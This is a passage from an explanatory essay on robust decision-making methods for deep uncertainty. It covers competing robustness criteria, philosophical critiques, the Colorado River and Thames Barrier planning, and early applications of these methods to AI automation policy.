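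The Agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one. In December 2025 it published maps of two areas where a new barrier might go, 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, and it wants to secure the land it needs there by 2050. Greenwich Wire reports that it has also intervened in planning applications close to the existing barrier. Reserving land worsens London's shortage of housing sites, and the Agency will never use most of the land it is protecting. It can free some of that land by narrowing down the sites early, but if the sea then rises faster than expected, it may need a site it has already given up.

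## What counts as robust, and whether probabilities return unnoticed

The Environment Agency will eventually have to choose one of its seven options for the Thames Barrier. Stress tests can show how each option would perform in each future, but the planner still has to decide which mix of good and bad results to prefer. Researchers usually recommend a "robust" choice, though they define the word in several ways, and the definitions can favour different options.

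### Five criteria, five winners

An invented city is choosing between five strategies for its water supply. The table shows each strategy's net benefit, in millions of dollars, if the flow of the city's river stays the same or falls by up to 40%.

| Strategy | No change | −10% | −20% | −30% | −40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 120 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Small reservoir | 70 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
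| Large reservoir | 20 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Recycling | 60 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Desalination | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The city considers $50 million or more acceptable, and its best guess is that the flow will fall by 10%. In the formulas below, *f*(*d*, *s*) is the benefit of strategy *d* in future *s*.

A very cautious city would rank each strategy by its worst future and choose the one with the highest score:

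worst case = min over *s* of *f*(*d*, *s*)

Desalination is the most cautious choice because it yields $40 million whatever happens. But this is below the city's minimum of $50 million, so the city finds it unacceptable in every future.

Regret is the gap between a strategy's result and the best result that any available strategy would have achieved in the same future:

regret(*d*, *s*) = max over *d*′ of *f*(*d*′, *s*) − *f*(*d*, *s*)

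Under minimax regret, the city picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which is the small reservoir. Its largest regret is $50 million, which occurs if the flow doesn't change, because the existing system would have earned $120 million instead of $70 million. Every other strategy has a regret of at least $60 million in some future.

The usual measure in robust satisficing is the share of futures in which a strategy does well enough. If *f*\* is the acceptable level, then

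share = number of futures with *f*(*d*, *s*) ≥ *f*\* / number of futures

The large reservoir wins with four futures out of five.

The management scientist Martin Starr proposed another criterion in 1966. Under Starr's domain criterion, the city considers every possible set of probabilities *p*ₛ for the five futures. It then works out under what share of these sets each strategy has the highest expected benefit:

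expected benefit = Σₛ *p*ₛ × *f*(*d*, *s*)

The existing system ranks first under about 60% of the possible sets, because it earns so much in the wetter futures. The name "Starr's domain criterion" can cause confusion, because *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the simple share of acceptable futures.

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best guess *ũ* and measures how far conditions can move from it before a strategy fails:

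*h*(*d*) = the largest *h* such that *f*(*d*, *u*) ≥ *f*\* for every *u* within *h* of *ũ*

Here *u* is the actual change in flow. Recycling ranks first because it is acceptable in every listed future within 10 percentage points of the guess. The other four options fail either at the guess or in one of the futures next to it. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes this kind of reasoning as a general standard of rational choice when probabilities are unknown. Under this standard, a person decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that delivers it under the widest set of circumstances.

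Each criterion therefore leads to a different strategy. The choice also depends on where the city sets the acceptable level. If the city lowered it from $50 million to $40 million, desalination would pass in every future and would rank first on the share of acceptable futures and on info-gap, as well as on the worst case.

### Where an info-gap analysis starts

If the city's best guess were a 30% fall in flow instead of 10%, recycling would fail even if the guess were right. The large reservoir would win, because it would pass in every future within 20 points of that guess. This dependence on the starting guess is the main criticism of info-gap theory, and the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has pressed it for years. Under deep uncertainty the guess may be badly wrong, so it is strange to concentrate the test on futures close to it. McPhail and colleagues cite Sniedovich's work and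 use only criteria that don't require a best estimate.

Defenders of info-gap answer that the analysis measures how wrong the guess can be, without assuming that the guess is reliable, and that the distance *h* has no upper limit. Analysts can also repeat the calculation from other guesses and for other acceptable levels.

This answer is only partly convincing. The distance has no upper limit, but the measurement stops at the first failure. With a guess of 10%, the large reservoir's score doesn't count its passes in the three driest futures, because it fails if the flow stays the same. Repeating the analysis from several guesses would reveal this, but different guesses would then favor different options, and the city would have to judge which guess to trust. Info-gap suits a system whose operators have a well-supported estimate and want to know their margin of error.

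### What counting futures assumes

Choosing the strategy with the largest share of acceptable futures amounts to treating all futures as equally likely, although calculating the share requires no best guess or stated probabilities. Suppose the city gives each of its five futures a probability of one fifth, and scores a strategy 1 where it is acceptable and 0 where it is not. The large reservoir is acceptable in four futures, so its expected score is 4 × 1/5, or 0.8, which equals its share. The same holds for every strategy, so the one with the largest share also has the highest expected score. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted this equivalence in 1972 for an early measure of robustness.

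When every future gets equal weight, the result depends on how the analysts list the futures. Suppose they decide that the timing of rain matters, and replace the "no change" future with three versions that differ only in timing. If each option performs the same in all three as it did in the original, the large reservoir is acceptable in four of seven futures and recycling in five. Recycling now wins, although the analysts have learned nothing new about the river. The same problem arises in Stainforth and colleagues' example of the falling ice, where the share of model runs depended on how the modeller expressed a parameter.

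In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether RDM depends on probabilities in this way. They begin with the main objection to ordinary decision analysis behind RDM, which is that a policy may look best under someone's preferred probabilities but be disastrous under others that the evidence does not exclude. One response is to keep every probability assignment that fits the evidence and imagine a committee in which each member holds one of them.

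The committee then needs a rule for choosing. If a policy is permissible whenever any member ranks it first, one eccentric member can approve it. If the committee ranks policies by their lowest expected value, only the most pessimistic member's estimate of each policy counts. A supporter of robustness will object that most members disagree with the eccentric or the pessimist. But there may be infinitely many members, so "most" is undefined until someone assigns weights to parts of the committee, and these weights look like probabilities of probabilities.

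The statistician Leonard Savage had shown that weighting several possible probabilities reduces them to one. If the city gives equal weight to the view that a dry future has a 10% chance and the view that it has a 30% chance, the average is 20%. The city then has the single probability that analysts said nobody could supply.

Mogensen and Thorstad also offer a defence of RDM. A set of weights is a probability distribution only if exactly one of the weighted items is true. Some philosophers hold that when the evidence is vague, the right attitude is equally vague, and that no single member of the committee has the correct probabilities. On that view, the weights measure how widely a policy is supported rather than how likely any member is to be right. In the published version, *Tough enough?* (2022), Mogensen and Thorstad remain unsure whether this will persuade people, and point out that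 RDM's developers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists.

The defence also does not cover counting futures, which is what RDM analysts usually do. Exactly one future will happen, so weights on futures behave just like probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this version of the objection "harder to evade".

### Carbon taxes in 1,611 futures

Their example is an early RDM study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert's (2000) *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, which compared a carbon tax with a combination of the tax and a subsidy for low-emission energy. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon. The subsidy ended once low-emission technology had half the market, or after 15 years if its share was below 20%. In the computer model, firms and other energy users with different preferences chose between three kinds of technology and learned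 from each other's experience.

A search algorithm found 1,611 combinations of the model's uncertain inputs that matched the energy market and emissions of 1995 and did not let new technology spread faster than it had in the past. Robalino and Lempert used these combinations to find out which inputs most affected the market share of low-emission technology, and chose four. They added the damage from climate change as a fifth, then compared the policies on a regular grid of these five inputs, holding the others at their averages. They did not compare policies by giving each of the 1,611 combinations equal weight, which would have made little sense because the number found in any region depends partly on how the algorithm searches.

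Robalino and Lempert measured regret in economic output up to 2045. The tax alone did best in a "classical" economy, where users have similar tastes, learn little from each other and see few cost savings as a technology spreads. The combination did better when tastes varied more and learning and cost savings were larger, because the subsidy encouraged early users whose experience helped everyone else. They then worked backwards to the beliefs that would justify each policy, and concluded that a policymaker should prefer the combination if the odds that such social benefits matter are about 1 to 2, a probability of roughly one third.

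This probability is explicit, but the analysis still uses equal weights. Robalino and Lempert varied the probability of a classical economy, then divided the remainder equally among five degrees of departure from it. They also divided the probability of higher climate damage equally between two levels.

An invented example shows how much the equal division can matter. Suppose the tax alone is better by 1.5 units in a classical economy, and the combination is better by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units in the five non-classical cases. With equal weights, the combination's average advantage in those five cases is 3 units, so it is worth choosing if the chance of a non-classical economy is above one third. If only the mildest of the five is realistic, the advantage is 1 unit and the chance has to exceed 60%.

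Mogensen and Thorstad wrote in their working paper that the study treated its scenarios as "equally-weighted". In the published version, they dropped this wording and wrote that the study mapped the best policy under different probabilities. Both descriptions are partly right, because the weights vary between the groups of futures but are equal within each group.

One part of the study does not rely on weights. Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 further sets of inputs for cases in which the tax alone did better than the combination. The only new cases they found were those where users learned nothing from each other, where they learned little and had identical tastes, or where energy costs did not affect growth. At some other points, the model's results varied too much by chance to show which policy was better. Someone who thinks the real economy matches one of the cases favouring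 the tax alone has a reason to reject the combination, however many other futures favour it. This search requires only a judgement that such failures are possible, but probabilities return when analysts summarise the failures in a single score.

### Good enough or best

A preference for robustness does not by itself explain why anyone should satisfice, or settle for "good enough". Starr's criterion favours the strategy that is best under the most sets of probabilities, so a planner who uses it seeks robustness and still optimises. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore look for a separate reason to satisfice.

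The economist Herbert Simon, whose work RDM's developers cite, gave a practical reason for accepting a good-enough option. People who examine options one at a time, as a house-hunter might, can save effort by stopping at the first that meets their needs. But RDM analysts compare finished strategies side by side, and once they have the results for all of them, they save no effort by choosing the first adequate one.

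The philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that a person may reasonably accept less than the best even when the best is just as easy to get. A homeowner, for example, could turn down a higher offer because a lower one is already enough. In policy, this view could permit a plan that does worse than another in every future, as long as both are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this result by treating robust satisficing as a minimum requirement. Planners can first find the strategies that meet it, then discard any that another strategy beats in every future.

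Their most original argument against Starr's criterion comes from voting theory. Suppose 60% of the committee prefers a mixture of tax and subsidy and 40% prefers the tax alone. If each member has one vote, the mixture wins. If someone adds a second mixture with a more generous subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between the two mixtures, and the tax then wins with 40%. Starr's criterion has this flaw because it counts only first choices. If members can approve every policy they find acceptable, most supporters of one mixture will probably approve the other too, so adding the second mixture no longer makes the tax win. This is a serious problem for policy analysis because analysts can divide almost any policy into as many variants as they like.

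Approval voting gives this protection only if the standard for approval does not depend on which options are available, and regret does depend on them. If an engineer proposed a pipeline for the invented city that would yield $120 million if the flow fell by 40% and nothing otherwise, the small reservoir's largest regret would rise from $50 million to $90 million, while desalination's would stay at $80 million. Desalination would then have the smallest maximum regret, though neither project had changed and the pipeline had a regret of $120 million. The large reservoir would still pass in four of the five futures, because the city judges it against a fixed standard of $50 million.

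Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold, which would change common RDM practice. Lempert and colleagues had defended regret, arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to consistency, and add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret.

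That last argument is strong for disasters but weaker for an ordinary water plan, where a city may reasonably care about having missed a much cheaper option. Someone also has to choose the fixed threshold, and the different results for desalination at $40 million and $50 million show how much can depend on that choice. Mogensen and Thorstad show that approval voting has an advantage over counting first choices, but they admit they haven't shown that it is better than other voting methods that need no threshold. They regard this gap as the biggest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

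### Choosing the rows and columns

Supporters of RDM can reply that choosing a winner was never its main purpose. Helgeson (2018) had already made a similar argument in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*. Decision theorists usually start from a finished table, with actions in the rows, possible states of the world in the columns and a consequence in each cell. They have many rules for choosing a row, but much less advice on which rows and columns to include. Helgeson argues that as uncertainty deepens, more of the difficulty lies in setting up the table, and that methods such as decision-scaling, scenario discovery and adaptive planning mainly help with that.

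In the Boston example, decision-scaling left a table with only two columns, one for climates in which the tested plan works and one for climates in which it fails. Because the boundary between them depends on that plan, the plan has a special place in the comparison, which decision theorists would normally object to. Helgeson suggests that analysts can compensate by repeating the exercise starting from other plans, though this produces several tables instead of one.

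This is a good defence of the methods, but analysts still have to choose a criterion. Mogensen and Thorstad respond that an analyst needs some idea of a good decision to know which information to present. For example, as Helgeson recounts, the California water study that introduced an early form of scenario discovery counted the state's base plan as a failure whenever another strategy beat it by more than a set amount. One of its two scenarios, "Soft Landing", therefore described futures in which the state built too much. If the analysts had instead used a fixed limit on total cost, they might not have counted many of those futures as failures, and managers would have seen a different picture of the plan's weaknesses.

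### How often the ranking changes

The invented table exaggerates the problem, because its numbers were chosen to make the criteria disagree. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) review comparisons on more realistic cases. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) compared two measures based on regret with two based on acceptable performance. The choice of measure could significantly affect which strategy ranked first, although the two regret measures tended to agree. Lempert and Collins had earlier found that maximising expected value, taking precautions and minimising regret gave similar results. *How robust is a robust policy?* applied five criteria to European energy policy and recommended using several, because each emphasises a different aspect of robustness.

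The result of a robustness test can depend on the futures used as well as the criterion. McPhail and colleagues (2020, *Water Resources Research*) used a version of the imaginary lake town from the work on many-objective RDM. They evaluated 4,611 pollution-control strategies with eleven criteria over many sets of 20 to 100 futures. Some sets spread the futures evenly over the possible values of five uncertain inputs, some clustered them around four contrasting futures, and some ran from the worst conditions to the best.

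The robustness scores often differed by more than 10% between sets, but the rankings changed much less. McPhail and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of strategies and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. Agreement was high for most criteria but lower for some that measure the shape of the spread in results. It was also lower for ranking strategies by their best case when the goal was to keep pollution below a critical level, because almost every strategy could achieve that goal all the time in some favourable future, which left most of them tied.

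A planner should therefore trust the order of the strategies more than a statement such as "this plan succeeds in 80% of futures". Even the order may be less reliable than the study suggests, because Kendall's tau covers millions of pairs and can be high even if the top few strategies change places. All the sets also used the same input ranges, and the study did not test what happens if those ranges are too narrow.

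Other evidence suggests that the choice of range can reverse the result. McPhail and colleagues cite a study of airport planning in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but lost to it over a wider range. Similarly, if the invented city's analysts considered falls in flow only up to 20%, the existing system would have the smallest maximum regret, at $20 million, and the city would keep a system that yields nothing if the flow falls by 40%.

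## Evidence that these methods improve decisions

A planner who has chosen a criterion and a range of futures may still wonder whether a conventional study would have led to the same decision with less effort. Supporters of stress tests claim that the tests reveal weaknesses a projection-led study would miss, that people choose differently after seeing the results, and that their choices turn out better. There is some evidence for the first two claims, but almost none about how the choices turn out.

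### Weaknesses that projections miss

The most direct check is to apply both approaches to the same system. In *Using both top-down and bottom-up approaches to assess environmental outcomes* (2025), Traill, Lang and colleagues did this for the agency that holds water for rivers and wetlands in Victoria, Australia. They did a top-down analysis of every catchment where the agency has significant holdings, then compared the results with three bottom-up methods: machine-learning imitations of the water model for one catchment, a simplified monthly model of another, and statistical formulas that predict water allocations from annual inflow.

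The results of the two approaches "generally aligned", except on how vulnerable two of the systems were relative to others. The bottom-up methods also showed how reliability changed between and beyond the climates in the top-down scenarios. This is modest support for stress tests, because a manager who had seen only the top-down results would have reached much the same view of most systems, and the comparison cannot show which approach was right about the other two. Some of the agreement also arose because the machine-learning models were trained on the top-down runs.

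The Boston and Niger studies offer more striking examples, such as the shortfall in dry-season flow that the irrigation plan itself caused. They show what a stress test can find, but not how often a competent top-down team would have missed it. Most stress tests also vary only average rainfall and temperature, which may remove much of their advantage.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared three variants of RDM on the imaginary lake town. The original many-objective RDM searches for strategies in a single reference future. Multi-scenario RDM repeats the search in futures where the first strategies did badly. Robust optimisation scores every candidate over a whole set of futures during the search.

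The more the search took robustness into account, the more robust the strategies were in the final test, but the worse they did in individual reference futures. Letting the town adjust its policy over time made strategies more robust but didn't reduce this trade-off. Bartholomew and Kwakkel considered the multi-scenario variant a practical compromise that required a reasonable amount of computing. Their comparison helps an analyst choose between variants of RDM, but it can't show whether a real town would do better with any of them than with a good projection.

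### The Colorado River

The longest record of a robust method in use comes from the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. *As #ColoradoRiver negotiations near a critical deadline* (Jenkins, 2025) describes how the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, came to adopt one. In 2007 the states agreed on rules for sharing shortages, using the Bureau's calculations of how likely various options were to succeed. The Bureau then found that climate models did not match what was happening on the river. One set of projections for future flow ranged from under 5 million to over 45 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). The upper figure is twice the flow in 1983, when a flood nearly destroyed Glen Canyon Dam.

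RAND joined the Bureau's Colorado River Basin Study in January 2012 to help find the river system's weaknesses. The 24,000 futures were based on recent river flows, reconstructions of flows in the distant past, climate projections and several forecasts of demand. Analysts judged the results on 26 measures, including water supply, energy and recreation.

Lempert reproduces a later RAND analysis that turned the results into a timetable. To be ready for flows below the historical average, planners in the lower half of the basin would need no new measures by 2020, 1.9 million acre-feet of savings or new supply by 2030, and 3.9 million by 2060. But in 2019 the states had to add a Drought Contingency Plan to the 2007 rules. The timetable covered only one scenario, and planners were supposed to switch to a harsher one if the river became drier, but they would have had to notice the change and switch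 very early.

The 2012 study had little immediate effect on the people it was meant to help. RAND's presentations baffled the states' water managers, and Carly Jerla, who leads the Bureau's long-term planning, told Jenkins she doubted anyone had really understood them. RAND's involvement ended soon after the study, but the Bureau's modellers kept working on the methods. In 2017 a team used a search algorithm to find a way of operating Lake Mead that outperformed the 2007 rules in simulations.

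The algorithm could also produce absurd plans. When the team set it to make shortages as rare as possible, its plan delayed cuts until Lake Mead was too low to release any water. California, Arizona and Nevada would then lose six million acre-feet at once, about as much as they use from the river in a year. The Bureau and the states ended up using the algorithm mainly to test strategies that people had designed.

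In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation made the approach central to its draft environmental impact statement, the analysis a US agency publishes before a major decision. *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft on decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), explains the design. Analysts tested each set of operating rules in 1,200 futures, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels. They measured robustness as the share of futures in which the rules met a goal, then used PRIM to find the flow below which the rules were likely to fail. They applied PRIM to one flow statistic at a time to keep the results readable. They set each threshold so that the rules met the goal in about 90% of the futures above it.

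One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Powell, the reservoir behind Glen Canyon Dam, at least 3,500 feet above sea level, ten feet above the lowest level at which the dam can generate electricity. Under one set of rules, the lake was likely to drop below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a decade. The driest decade on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. These rules will therefore probably fail unless the coming decades are wetter than that one, and planners can conclude this without a climate projection. However, the two figures differ by less than 1%, so a small error in the river model could mean that the true threshold is below the 2012 to 2021 average.

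The Bureau of Reclamation had also launched a website in 2023 where anyone could design operating rules and test them. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. The Bureau says the site played a major role in shaping one of the draft's alternatives and helped agencies define the goals behind another. This is clearer evidence of influence than the Inland Empire study, because it connects the analysis to specific operating rules. But the Bureau was assessing its own tool, and it later preferred an alternative that was not in the draft.

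The final statement, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), came out in July. *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* (Callihan, 2026) confirms that it kept the method. The Bureau had intended to set rules for about twenty years, but it chose a ten-year framework within which it expects to write new rules every two years. It gives the states' failure to agree as its reason for not setting longer-lasting rules, although the framework resembles an adaptive pathway. The framework also leaves much of the response undecided. If forecasts put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000, the Bureau will consult on what further action to take, whereas planners on the Thames fixed the height of each defence in advance.

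People who used the analysis valued it without expecting it to settle the dispute. Nolie Templeton of the Central Arizona Project, which supplies Phoenix and Tucson, told Jenkins that the idea of critical thresholds had resonated in her agency, but that when the method was applied to any particular choice, the answer was always "It depends". In comments published by Audubon (2026), conservation groups praised the draft for testing the rules in a hotter, drier basin and dropping the assumption that flows would soon recover.

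None of this produced a deal. *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) reported in June that talks were deadlocked during the river's worst water year on record. The states disagree about how much water each is legally owed, which a stress test cannot resolve. The federal government adopted the framework on 21 August. Both reservoirs had just hit record lows, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

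### Experiments with users

On the Colorado River, the effect of the analysis is hard to separate from the effects of the drought, the law and the personalities involved, but an experiment can isolate it. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and an uncertain future. All participants explored a large set of options with a computer tool. One group's tool described the uncertainty through scenarios and the other's through forecasts, which an earlier project page of the same title, from the Center for Climate Systems Research, describes as best-estimate probabilities.

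Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the attention this group paid to the worst futures. The experiment is good evidence that how analysts present uncertainty changes what people choose. Whether the scenario group chose better depends on how likely those worst futures were. If they were very unlikely, the group may have given up a larger catch in most years to guard against a collapse that would almost never happen. The project page describes choosing the successful adaptive strategy as the "right" decision, so the researchers built a view of good decisions into the test.

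Few other experiments exist. Phadnis (2017) searched the literature on scenario planning, an older and much more widely used practice, and found only three experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement, all with students as subjects. Two tested whether scenarios changed people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and the students rated their own decisions as better. Phadnis also mentions a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster, but successful companies may have more money to spend on planning.

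An earlier European Environment Agency review, *Looking back on looking forward*, reached a similar view of environmental policy. It found a shortage of research and warned that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if the people involved don't support them or if they fit poorly into the organisation meant to use them.

### Whether the choices turn out better

Lempert and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that empirical tests were needed to show whether RDM leads to better decisions. Twenty years later, nobody has a convincing test. Many adaptation projects are built for conditions decades away, and planners can't observe what would have happened under the plan they rejected.

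Even with perfect records of results, researchers would need a long time to detect a difference between the methods. Suppose a robust method leads towns to build sea walls that fail only in a 1-in-1,000-year storm, while a conventional method leads to walls that fail in a 1-in-500-year storm. Over 50 years, about 5% of the towns using the robust method would flood, compared with about 10% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow nearly 500 towns in each group for all 50 years. They would need more if the towns were close together, because one storm could flood many of them.

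The Colorado River offers some evidence on whether relying on predictions leads to bad decisions. Jenkins writes that conditions on the river repeatedly turned out worse than managers had been told to expect. The Bureau of Reclamation itself concludes that the measures taken over the past two decades were not robust enough to stop the reservoirs' decline.

This supports Lempert's view that predictions can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a stress test would have saved the reservoirs. In the talks that began in 2005, the states deliberately avoided the hardest legal questions, and they might have rejected deeper cuts whatever the analysis showed. The new rules won't provide a clear test either. If the reservoirs recover, a few snowy winters may be the cause. If they keep falling, the Bureau can cite its warning that even unprecedented cuts may not be enough in a critically dry future.

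Researchers could get a partial answer sooner by testing the methods on past data. They could give two teams only the data available in 1990, have one start from projections and the other from thresholds, and compare how their plans would have performed in the weather since then. They would have to disguise the river, because anyone who recognised the Colorado would know that a drought was coming.

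### When projections are the better starting point

Nobody has shown that stress tests lead to better results, so a planner needs a reason to pay for one. In several situations, starting with projections makes more sense.

One case where planners may not need to start from thresholds is when the projections agree. If every credible model shows hotter summers, a hospital can install more cooling without first working out the temperatures at which its wards become unsafe. The projections may be enough to decide which way to act, so that planners only have to decide how much to do.

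Regulators often need a single number that engineers can easily apply and inspectors can easily check. Britain's 20% allowance for river floods met that need, although it did not suit every catchment. A stress test can show that such a number is wrong, as one did in Britain, but it cannot produce a single replacement unless someone also decides which future climates the defences should withstand.

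The cost of stress testing matters most when an agency has many small sites. Suppose a county has 500 road culverts, stress-testing one costs $40,000, and fitting a 20% larger pipe adds $5,000. Testing every culvert would cost $20 million, while enlarging every one would cost $2.5 million. In Victoria, Traill and colleagues covered all the relevant catchments with the top-down analysis, and note that bottom-up modelling can require far more computing. An agency can use projections to screen its sites and stress-test only the few where a mistake would be expensive.

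A stress test also requires a model of the system, which many organisations don't have. Without one, they can still use projections of rainfall or heat to see which hazards to expect more of, though estimating the resulting damage also takes a model. But a guide from UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for towns and cities, recommends a top-down approach for water utilities that have the necessary data and a bottom-up approach for those that cannot easily get it. This makes sense if bottom-up analysis can be as simple as asking operators which droughts and floods have caused trouble. For example, a utility that knows the river level at which its intake runs dry has a useful threshold without any simulation.

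Finally, forecasts are valuable where people can check them. Reservoir operators may have only hours or days to decide whether to release water before a storm, and weather forecasts for that period have a known track record. In *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations*, Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025) propose using robust methods to strengthen operations that still rely on these forecasts.

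Planners can combine top-down and bottom-up approaches in one study. Kucharski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2024) do this in *Bridging the Gap Between Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up Climate Vulnerability Assessments* by using knowledge of climate processes to design stress-test scenarios.

### Time, skill and models

The Colorado analysis shows how much work a full study can take. The Bureau gave six training webinars in 2023 so that states, tribes and other users could follow the results. It then had to agree on performance goals for 17 subjects, from electricity to fish, which took three to six meetings each, or 51 to 102 in total. The study also required computing and separate models for matters such as water temperature and dust. The Bureau had the advantage of a river model that it had been developing with the University of Colorado since the mid-1990s.

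Most organisations lack the resources for this, and many don't need it. Wallace, Wainger and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, summarise seminars held for agencies that manage California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. They consider the effort worthwhile for decisions that are complex, costly and hard to reverse. For other decisions, they suggest choosing a plan in the usual way and then testing it against a few extreme scenarios. This would catch some serious weaknesses with little effort, although people tend to leave out the extremes they find hard to imagine. Wallace and colleagues also found that adoption sometimes depends on one enthusiastic person who understands the method. An agency can lose that knowledge when the person leaves.

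Even with more effort, the results depend on the system model, because any error in the Colorado model affects all 1,200 futures. Analysts can compare the model with past reservoir levels, but that check is weakest for the very dry futures the stress test is meant to explore. A projection-led study using the same river model has the same problem, but a planner may trust thousands of runs more than a handful.

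## Robust decision methods already tried on AI policy

A stress test needs a model of the system, and few areas of AI policy have one. The economy is an exception, because economists have long modelled how machines take over work. The RAND study *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), the fullest application of RDM to AI so far, uses such a model to look for automation policies that would maintain or speed up growth without greatly increasing inequality, however AI develops.

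### Subsidising the right kind of automation

The model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, from vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. In a hypothetical insurance office, handling a claim takes ten steps. Staff do six steps that take an hour each, and software does the other four in 15 minutes each, so a claim takes seven hours. Vertical automation that doubles the software's speed cuts this to six and a half hours, but the staff still have six hours of work. If horizontal automation instead gives the software a fifth step, which also takes it 15 minutes, the claim takes six and a quarter hours and the staff's work falls to five.

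Vertical automation alone cannot bring a claim below six hours, because the office needs every step and people still do six of them. Economists call such tasks complements. Slow tasks hold back the rest less when other tasks can partly replace them. Sytsma varied the degree of complementarity, the rates of automation and the productivity gains across thousands of simulated futures.

The policy levers were incentives and disincentives for automation, combined into 81 packages. Sytsma scored the packages on annual growth in income and in inequality, on regret, and on robustness, defined as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across the scenarios. As with the water strategies, this probability is the share of simulated futures in which a package achieves that outcome, not a forecast.

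All the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whichever goal Sytsma set. Some also strongly encouraged horizontal automation, while others held it back moderately. The choice between them depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. A government could therefore support vertical automation without settling either question, and would need evidence on both only to decide about horizontal automation. If it mainly wants to keep growth at its historical rate and limit inequality, Sytsma suggests holding horizontal automation back.

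As the target rose toward transformative growth, meeting it required increasingly specific policies and technological conditions, even when the government accepted more inequality. One possible reason, illustrated by the insurance office, is that making software faster brings diminishing gains while people still do most of the steps.

The result would be hard to put into practice because governments cannot yet tell the two kinds of automation apart well enough. Sytsma recommends research on how to measure them in firms and industries. With general-purpose AI, the two kinds may be inseparable. A new version of a chatbot may answer routine questions better, which is vertical automation, and also handle complaints that used to go to staff, which is horizontal automation. If most subsidies for one also pay for the other, a government can't choose a package that encourages only vertical automation.

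The measures also leave out much of what worries people about AI. More capable systems could cause accidents or help attackers, but scores based on income and inequality don't count those harms. The support for vertical automation is therefore robust only to economic uncertainty, and a government would have to assess separately how vertical automation affects safety.

### What safety would have to be worth

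A follow-up study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), assumes that developers have solved the safety problem. It compares an economy that uses AI only as tools to assist people with one that also has AI agents, which can copy themselves and do tasks at least as well as people. In simulations from 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grew faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6) and ended up about 3.6 times as large.

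An extra 3.8 percentage points of growth a year would only roughly double an economy in twenty years. The larger figure probably reflects a minority of runs with explosive growth, since the economy with agents was several orders of magnitude larger in some of them. In an analysis using an algorithm similar to CART, the results depended most on how efficiently computing power turns into AI agents and how much the economy invests in computing.

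Sytsma also calculates that benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP to justify doing without agents, depending on attitudes to risk. Dividing these figures by the cost of a disaster gives a break-even probability like the one for a water agency's hedge. If giving up agents would prevent a disaster costing 20 times annual GDP, doing so would be worthwhile when the disaster's probability exceeded 6% at the lower figure, or 14% at the higher one. People who disagree about the exact risk might still agree on which side of that range it lies. However, the study compares two extreme cases and includes no policies between them, so it is not a full RDM analysis.

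### A threshold found and then dismissed

Seven years earlier, Spaanderman (2018) had applied RDM to the subject in *Economies of the future*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Spaanderman simulated the Dutch labour market under many rates of automation and used PRIM to analyse the results. At the time, machines were replacing at most 0.51% of labour hours a year. Even at considerably higher rates, simulated unemployment mostly stayed between 2% and 6%, because workers retrained or moved to other jobs.

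Unemployment rose significantly above its current level only when machines replaced manual and routine work two to three times as fast and also replaced abstract work, the kind highly skilled people do, at 0.57% a year. At that rate, machines would replace about 11% of abstract work over 20 years, whereas research at the time pointed to between 1% and 1.5%. Spaanderman therefore set these futures aside as contrary to the scientific consensus and concluded that technology was highly unlikely to raise Dutch unemployment.

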